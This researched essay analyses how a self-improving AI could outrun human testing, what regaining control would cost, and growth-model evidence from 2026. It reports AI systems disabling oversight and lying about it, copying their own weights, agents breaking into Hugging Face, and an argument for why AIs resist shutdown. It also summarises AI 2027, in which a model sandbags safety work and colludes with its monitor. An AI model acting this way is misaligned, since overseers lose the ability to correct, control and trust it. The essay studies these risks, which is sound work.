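# Runaway self-improving AI: how control could be lost and what regaining it could cost

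## The scenario, where it comes from and the terms it needs

A runaway self-improving AI is a hypothetical AI system that designs more capable versions of itself faster than people can test or correct them. The underlying process, in which each system designs a better successor, is called recursive self-improvement. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. No runaway has happened, and for most of the idea's history people argued about whether one could. They have done much less work on what would follow if one did, and on what they would have to give up to regain control.

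The scenario has four stages. It begins with a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Engineers have a fair chance of finding this fault while the system stays unchanged. In the second stage, the system redesigns itself or builds its successors at a rising rate. If a safety test takes three weeks and a new version arrives every three days, seven newer versions will exist by the time the test ends. The third stage is disorder, and the system is now a rogue AI, meaning one responsible for a loss of control. Payments, deliveries or power fail, partly because the AI damages or takes over the computers that run them and partly because people switch those computers off to stop it. The last stage is recovery, which may not happen. It requires containment (stopping the AI from spreading or acting further), eradication (removing every working copy)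 and the slow restoration of services. In this scenario, many people die and the economy enters a depression, roughly defined as a fall in real output of about 10 percent or more, or a recession lasting more than two years.

Most of these stages can occur without the others. An AI can be misaligned, or escape human control, without ever improving itself. So evidence for one stage is only weak evidence for the others, and someone who finds runaway self-improvement far-fetched may still have reason to plan for regaining control.

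### From Turing and Good to Hawking

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry about intelligent machines back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Among computer scientists, it starts with Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing also mentioned a remedy, "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added, in remarks quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), that even then humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

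The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, explain to it how it was built and set it to work on a successor that was bigger and "far more economical". Good expected this to lead to an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant one faster than any before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

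Good also noted that a "selfish" machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The problem is more serious for a misaligned AI than he implied, because an AI that builds a successor runs the same risk its human developers ran, that the new system may pursue something else. This could slow the second stage. An AI can avoid the problem by adding hardware, but it may not be able to if it thoroughly redesigns itself.

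The version people still quote came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

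The step to better machines is hard to fault, since the definition does most of the work. The explosion needs a further premise, namely that the design problems do not get harder faster than the designers get better. An editor of the 1962 volume had already raised this doubt in a note under Good's essay: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. (A growth model can put numbers on that doubt.)

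Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it mentions the danger only as a proviso. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If the machine were not docile, the same paragraph would describe a catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues read it that way in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and treated the explosion as a risk to reduce. So did the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary (2014), he asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether people could arrange the starting conditions so as to survive an explosion.

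Stephen Hawking's warning came at the end of that year, in an interview that the BBC aired on 2 December. Once humans had developed artificial intelligence, he said, it would take off without them and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", as quoted in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). Humans, with their slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete and would be superseded". These remarks cover the second stage of the scenario and very little of the others. They don't explain why the machine would be a rival, or discuss whether people could recover after being superseded. An AI expert objected in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that Hawking was both right and wrong, and that people would never become "silicon slaves".

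### Misalignment and the off switch

A modern AI model may not do what its developers want, because they train it rather than write its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which this goes wrong. In goal misspecification, the developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the systems did not give correct answers more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

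The coin case also shows why testing can miss the fault. "Collect the coin" and "go to that spot" produce the same behaviour on every training level, so the difference appears only when the situation changes. A system that keeps redesigning itself will encounter many changed situations.

A system can have a reason to resist being switched off even if survival is not one of its goals. Suppose a system reaches its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running and *q* if someone switches it off. For most goals, *q* is lower than *p*. An agent that collects coins, for example, collects none while it is off. If resistance works with probability *s*, then resisting raises the chance of success by *s*(*p* − *q*). A system that selects actions for their results has a reason to resist whenever that gain outweighs the downsides of trying, such as the risk that developers notice and retrain it. The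 same reasoning applies to resisting retraining, since a system with a new goal will no longer work towards the old one.

A weak system has an *s* close to zero. It may comply with every shutdown and still have a goal that would give it reason to resist once its abilities grow. Good behaviour at one level of capability is therefore poor evidence about behaviour at the next, which is a problem when a system is being redesigned rapidly.

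This reason disappears if the task is already finished or if obeying the operator is part of the goal, because *q* is then at least as high as *p*. The argument also assumes a system that consistently chooses actions for their long-run results, and it is not obvious how closely trained models fit that description. Bengio and colleagues make the point about shutdown only briefly, and their evidence comes from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers.

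In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet combine such skills over long periods in the real world. They report that some experts think AI systems never will, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour first. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People could also lose control of an AI without misalignment. A person could deliberately direct an AI to undermine control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, add that malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if the alignment problem were solved.

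### What counts as losing control

The phrase "loss of control" sounds final, and under some definitions it is. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research for governments, has described it differently in each edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced that last phrase and described regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

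The change in wording also changes the meaning. Suppose a government knows it can stop a rogue AI by cutting the power to half a continent, but hesitates because of what that would do to the people living there. The 2025 wording fits this case badly because there is a clear path to regaining control. The 2026 wording fits well, and this is the case in which recovery brings a depression.

Gruetzemacher builds a planning framework on the two halves of the new definition. Governments need response plans for cases where regaining control is extremely costly. No response plan helps where regaining control is impossible, so the only useful work on those cases happens beforehand. Engineers can close off routes to a takeover so that regaining control becomes extremely costly instead of impossible. One proposal is to give power plants a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass by cyber means alone.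 Gruetzemacher thinks the subject has had so little study because many people, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, assume that an AI of this kind is unmanageable. If they are right about every such AI, no case belongs in the "extremely costly" half, and the fourth stage of the scenario never happens.

Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control, found no consensus and proposed three degrees of it instead. They rate scenarios by severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A Deviation causes some harm but stays below the US Department of Homeland Security's economic threshold for national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, though doing so may require great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe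 as possible, with human extinction as the defining case.

The scheme is useful, and this kind of hard-won recovery falls under Bounded. But the scheme's most severe end leaves out worlds in which people survive permanently under an AI they cannot remove, which Gruetzemacher explicitly counts among the impossible cases. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because its nature is uncertain. They also use economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence when they plot twelve scenarios from the literature, so the two axes are less independent on the chart than in the definitions.

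Legal texts tend to define loss of control more broadly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be lasting. A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal lists, among other things, an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes many ordinary software faults.

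In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that nearly everyone in this debate defines loss of control without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires four things. An entity (a person, firm or state) must be able to set and reset its goals. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides and intervenes. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances get in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. The goals of its parts must also agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

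On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. Whether control is lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. In the scenario, a government that disconnects its networks to strand a rogue AI may have regained control of the AI and, by the same act, lost control of the food supply. The other definitions do not capture this. But the definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, so their definition is better for describing the disorder than for deciding when to sound an alarm.

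| Definition | What marks a loss of control | Does it allow recovery at a cost? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | AI outside anyone's control, no clear path back | Poorly: a known but ruinous remedy is still a path |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | AI outside anyone's control; regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Yes, in the first half of the definition |
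| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, and cheap recovery too |
| Stix and colleagues, Bounded | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues, Strict | Maximal and permanent harm | No |
| Chin and colleagues | People cannot set goals and reliably achieve them | Yes, by degrees |

### Two bills

The "cost" in these definitions includes both the damage the AI does and the damage done by the measures that stop it. Suppose a hospital loses power and patients die because their ventilators stop. Those deaths count as damage from the AI if it took down the grid, but as damage from the response if the authorities cut the power to deny the AI its computers. A total that does not separate the two is of little use to anyone deciding whether to cut the power.

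Gruetzemacher distinguishes the harm an AI incident causes from the harm caused by the response, and expects both to be extreme in any incident that calls for wide restrictions on infrastructure. Days without digital networks could break supply chains, and a power shutdown on the largest scale would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Because people decide whether to order a shutdown, a false alarm can lead to this second kind of harm even when the AI has done none. Governments can reduce the harm of a shutdown in advance by preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who expect a shutdown to be survivable are more likely to order one when they must.

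Gruetzemacher suggests acting when the damage from the incident is of about the same order of magnitude as the damage the countermeasure would cause. This rule is sensible for a slow incident, but for a fast one it uses the wrong quantity. A shutdown prevents only future harm, and an AI that is improving quickly may have done very little harm by the last moment when it can be stopped without unacceptable damage. Acting on forecast harm is also risky, because if the forecast is wrong, the countermeasure causes damage without preventing any.

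The second cost, that of a shutdown, also grows with time. If a shutdown costs *m* a day and lasts *d* days, the total is at least roughly *m* × *d*, and probably more, because stocks of fuel, food and medicine run down and later days do more harm than early ones. The length of the shutdown depends mostly on how long eradication takes. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment while working copies survive would let the crisis start again, and a rogue AI could leave dormant copies of itself on consumer devices to restart once containment is lifted. The safest course would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the networks and computers outright, but Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do this unless the losses were already close to existential.

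Some losses are hard to attribute to either the AI or the countermeasures against it. For example, a bank might shut down its systems out of fear, even though it hasn't been attacked and isn't following an order or a plan. The simplest convention is to attribute a loss to the countermeasures if a person chose to switch the service off, and to the AI if its actions made the service fail. Under this convention, the bank's loss counts as a loss from countermeasures.

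## How fast self-improvement could run, and how fast it ran in 2026

The doubt about Good's intelligence explosion is whether added research effort can outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. A short growth model reduces this question to one number. The figures AI laboratories published in 2026 give some idea of its value, although most of them measure something else.

### The growth model

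Let *S* be the level of an AI's software. If *S* rose by the same percentage every month, growth would be exponential, but both effects change the percentage as *S* rises. The added research effort multiplies the growth rate by S^a, where *a* is the gain. The growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by S^b, where *b* is the drag. Write *d* for the gain minus the drag, and *k* for a constant that sets the starting pace. Then

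dS/dt = k · S^(1+d)

Integrating from *S* to 2*S* gives the time that one doubling takes. For any *d* other than 0, it is

T = (1 − 2^(−d)) / (k · d · S^d)

The next doubling starts from 2*S*, so *S*^*d* becomes 2^*d* times as large and nothing else in the formula changes. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−*d*) times as long as the last. Growth speeds up if *d* is above 0, stays exponential if *d* is 0, and slows down if *d* is below 0.

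*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers it runs twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes a little over one, and the whole infinite series would finish in eight months. No real machine could double its efficiency infinitely many times, so the model must break down before then.

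### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe *d* directly, because no AI yet does all of its own research. Eth and Davidson use a related quantity that people can estimate from past data, the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

The two numbers are easy to connect if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Let *Q* be all the research done so far. *Q* then grows at a rate proportional to *S*, since better software means more automated researchers. By the definition of *r*, *S* is proportional to Q^r. Differentiating and substituting for *Q* shows that dS/dt is proportional to S^(2−1/r), and matching this with the growth equation gives

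d = 1 − 1/r

So the gain is 1, the drag is 1/*r*, and *d* is above 0 exactly when *r* is above 1. Large teams partly duplicate each other's work, which shrinks the gain and the drag in the same proportion. This moves *d* closer to 0 without changing its sign.

Eth and Davidson's best single estimate of *r* came from Epoch AI, a research group that compared efficiency gains in computer vision with the number of researchers in the field. The median was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. That puts *d* near 0.3, with a range from about −0.25 to 0.6. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

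These figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for *r* to about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and they wanted the value of *r* with computing power fixed. That range corresponds to *d* between −1 and 0.5. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

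Later estimates have not settled whether *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty extends below 1, and they warn that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Counting researchers, for example, gives a student the same weight as a leading scientist.

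An *r* above 1 today also might not last. Any given computer has a limit on what software can make it do, and *r* must fall to 0 as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above human ability, which seems fair, but nobody knows where it is.

### When growth outpaces control

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. That is close to the recent pace, since Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Suppose also that each doubling counts as a new version, and that people need two months to test each version.

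| *d* | Equivalent *r* | Time for five doublings | First doubling to finish sooner than the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 35 months | None |
| 0 | 1 | 30 months | None |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 26 months | The 17th, which starts after 60 months |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 21 months | The 7th, which starts after 23 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17 months | The 5th, which starts after 15 months |

Five doublings multiply the software level by 32. They take 35 months if growth is slowing slightly (*d* = −0.1) and 26 months if it is speeding up slightly (*d* = 0.1). The two cases look much alike in the early years. The second doubling takes 6.4 months if growth is slowing and 5.6 months if it is speeding up, and present measures are too poor to tell those apart reliably.

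At *d* = 0.3, the sixth doubling takes 2.1 months and the seventh takes 1.7. From the seventh on, the test results for each version arrive after a version twice as good already exists. "Outpaces control" here means exactly that the doubling time is shorter than the time people need to test and correct a version.

The crossing comes when software has improved by a factor of (T₁/τ)^(1/d), where T₁ is the first doubling time and τ is the testing time. If T₁ is six months and τ is two months, that factor is 39 at *d* = 0.3 and about 59,000 at *d* = 0.1. A modest error in *d* therefore changes the time to the crossing from two years to five. Growth may well hit some other limit before software improves 59,000-fold.

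Cutting the test from two months to one moves the crossing at *d* = 0.3 only from about 23 months to about 27. To keep up for good, people would have to shorten testing at least as fast as the doubling time shrinks. AI could help, but then people would have to trust one AI's judgement of another, and some tests take a fixed amount of time however clever the tester is.

Control can also fail when *d* is below 0. Once AI automates all of its own research, the number of researchers could jump almost overnight, and Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time might drop to a month or two. In one of their examples, *r* is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle, yet the first three doublings each finish inside a two-month test, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. So even if progress must eventually slow down,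 people might not be able to keep up with it in the meantime.

### The laboratories' figures for 2026

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company approved in May, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September, Anthropic added a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

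Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the September figure and has a commercial interest in appearing far ahead. Even if the numbers are exactly right, they measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research progresses. If Claude did 26 percent of the work and people did the rest as before, the same staff would get through 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much. The share of code is an even less reliable guide to the speed of progress, because writing code is only one part of research and AI can write a lot of code that nobody needs.

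This is consistent with the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the report Anthropic issued with that model in September 2026, which found no sustained twofold acceleration. The finding is evidence against a runaway already under way, but it is weaker evidence about *d*. If the first doubling takes six months and *d* = 0.3, the pace of progress would take 16 months to double, so a laboratory in the first year of such a process would not see a twofold acceleration either.

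OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. The share of its research computing power that went to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In September, OpenAI published a chart of the median researcher's daily spending on AI. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes this spending as rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and he guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending on this scale suggests that researchers find the tools useful, but the chart does not show how much faster their research went.

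The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each further one percent improvement. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version. AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The test covers only one contest, but it measures progress, unlike most of the laboratories' numbers.

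### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to answer this with the data available by September. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and training computing power, stay fixed. They test whether a 1 percent rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, through all routes combined. In the growth equation that response is 1 + *d*, so this is the same as testing whether *d* is above 0.

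Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. A 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They also assume that a 1 percent rise in research effort yields a 1 percent rise in efficiency over the long run, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by more than 1 percent, which means each point must raise it by more than about 15 percent.

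To estimate how much each index point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent a point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. When METR surveyed technical workers, their answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, which would give roughly 2 to 4 percent a point.

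The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it assumes that effort and efficiency rise together, which amounts to setting *r* at 1. With Ho and Whitfill's highest central value, 1.9, the threshold would drop to about 8 percent, below the engineers' 9 percent. Crossing it would require both the survey answer and the high value of *r* to be right, so "not yet" remains the best reading of the evidence. But the gap is too narrow to be reassuring, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point is becoming worth more over time.

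These findings are consistent with the estimates of *r* above 1. Eth and Davidson consider the case where AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. Today people still do much of the work, and by Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds at most about 0.56 percent to research effort. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough after full automation.

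In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the authors say they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which has existed for years, while others mean only AI that improves itself without people. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean very little. The two also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming.

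On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) raised this question with governments in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if AI automated all the research, *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the example with a six-month first doubling and *d* = 0.3, a tenfold rise takes 29 months, so reaching it in 18 requires a shorter first doubling or a larger *d*. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes an even faster pace, with a year of algorithmic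 progress every week by September 2027.

These works agree with each other partly because they share authors. Eth, Davidson and Clark all co-wrote the September paper. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's June article, and Whitfill worked on both the estimates of *r* and the economics paper. The works draw on few independent measurements, and most of the raw data belongs to companies that release only some of it.

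Forecasts differ accordingly. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (hardware combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published an update forecasting that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all", according to the title listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

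More data may not bring the two sides together. *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found no consensus on whether progress would speed up or level off. People start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can read the same new figure in opposite ways. If the share of automated work rises, for instance, people who expect AI to take over the remaining tasks as well see an approaching explosion, while those who expect the remaining tasks to be hard to automate see the easy part coming to an end.

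### Computing power and training time

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers. If a laboratory gained a million automated researchers but no new chips, the researchers would wait a long time to run their experiments. By one estimate, experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10 percent.

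Suppose that research effort in the growth model combines thinking with experiments, and that doubling the thinking alone less than doubles the effort. If laboratories spend their money sensibly, the strength of this response is roughly researchers' share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. The gain in the model would then be 1/3 instead of 1, and *d* would be 1/3 − 1/*r*. Growth would speed up only if *r* were above 3, and nearly all the estimates are lower. At *r* = 1.4, each doubling would take 30 percent longer than the last.

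The reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The number of experiments then grows along with the amount of thinking, and the gain returns to 1.

So the disagreement depends on whether useful experiments stay the same size. They might not, because a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they think it is unclear whether experiments must grow that way. Small experiments can be informative, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.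 But one study found that algorithms for the first phase of training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at large scale and only 1.5 at small scale, so some improvements might be worth little without more chips. Researchers may have found algorithms that work better at large scale simply because their computing power was growing and they had no reason to look for any other kind.

The amount of hardware will probably keep growing too. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which makes an explosion inside a well-funded laboratory more likely than the fixed-hardware model implies. But a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power could have fewer chips than its developer did, and its experiments might help people find it.

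Training time is a separate bottleneck, and the most reassuring one. The longest training runs take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run of that length, a two-month test could finish before the next version appeared, however clever the designer was.

But training runs could get shorter. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes a fraction *c* of the time of the previous one. The total time then stays below 2/(1 − *c*) months, however many runs there are. That limit is 20 months if *c* is 0.9 and eight months if *c* is 0.75. The AI would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, leaving less for improving capability. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, and they cite an estimate that the wait for superhuman AI would be one to three times as long.

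An AI could also improve without a new training run, through shorter additional training or better tools and instructions. People who want to use training runs as checkpoints would also have to watch these smaller changes, since an AI could make many of them between runs.

### Hard problems and slow adoption

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples, while people still have to reach the high ones. On this view, the impressive results of 2026 show that AI quickly uses up the easy improvements, and the difficult ones will determine the speed of further progress. The small contributions in the NanoGPT contest fit this view well.

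Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that stage to zero, the total falls only by half. Progress looks explosive until efficiency has doubled, then stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it is a good reason not to project a few months of rapid gains very far ahead. But it doesn't rule out longer periods of rapid progress if AI learns to improve the second stage too, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

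In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI has become much better at many things but not at the work that would drive the self-improvement loop, which would be strong evidence that the loop is weak. GPT-6 Astra also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, which gives his view some support.

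One reply is that researchers were spending far more on AI by August than in February, which suggests that it was helping them. But AI can save people time on routine work without making the hard problems easier, so Naam's reading and the spending figures could both be correct. Flat results would also be weaker evidence if the tasks were all-or-nothing, because the scores would not show partial progress.

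A shortage of data could slow an intelligence explosion and also limit it to certain fields. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make up for this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that work. This method doesn't work in areas of biology where an experiment takes weeks and gives an unclear answer. AI could therefore get better quickly at improving algorithms while its other abilities grow slowly.

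The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A better model does not run a power station, for example, until somebody decides to let it. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) includes a similar caution in its account of investment in self-improving AI. People can also slow self-improvement on purpose, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects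 in the first three months of that year.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against expecting an intelligence explosion to transform the economy within months. It is a weaker argument against a rogue AI scenario, because an AI that breaks into a computer does not need the computer's owner to adopt it. An AI's ability to break into computers could also improve early, since it can check for itself whether an attempt worked. Slow adoption would still limit the damage. If fewer hospitals, power stations and warehouses depended on AI, people could keep more of them running after switching it off.

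## AI 2027: a takeover told step by step, with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tries to describe, in a month-by-month story, what the people in charge would see once new versions of an AI started to outrun the tests, and what they would have to give up to stop. A growth model can estimate when that point would come but can't provide these details. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. They and three co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

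A story is not evidence that its events will happen, and every added detail makes the whole less likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, another of the five, accepts this but thinks a specific case is worth working through even if it is improbable. To write in such detail, the authors had to decide who notices what, and when.

### Five models in two years

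The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its models to speed up AI research and uses each one to help build the next. AI 2027 expresses the speed-up as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a month as people alone would make in ten. Better algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress and extra chips for the rest, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

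| Model | Date in the story | Speed-up of research on algorithms | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times, later 2 | Researchers catch flattery and, in staged tests, lies |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Tests show that it might survive on its own after an escape, but not whether it would try |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, then 10 by June and 25 by August | People need several days to check one day of its work |
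| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Agent-3 monitors it but cannot follow its reasoning |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Not given | Its main monitor, Agent-4, is secretly on its side |

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet research goes only four times as fast, partly because experiments still need chips. Its authors and the sceptics disagree about how tight these bottlenecks are. Nobody can verify a figure like 50, and the authors think the events of 2027 could plausibly run five times slower or faster.

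OpenBrain does not intend to build a hostile system. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks, but rewards honesty only where the graders can check the answer. Early in training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. It does this less as training continues, but its developers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-3 does not plot against them, but after much more training of the same kind, Agent-4 does. It pursues research and influence, and treats its developers' rules as obstacles.

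Agent-4 waits instead of trying to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design Agent-5, which could be a far more powerful ally. But Agent-5 might not share Agent-4's goals, which is the problem Good raised with his "selfish" machine. Agent-4 therefore secretly studies how neural networks represent goals. It also deliberately does poor work on the safety research most likely to expose it.

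This is the least certain step in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer it as one specific hypothesis and acknowledge that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would develop. The story also assumes that the models stop reasoning in readable text. According to AI 2027, if the models still thought in mostly honest English at this stage, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

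### What the overseers know

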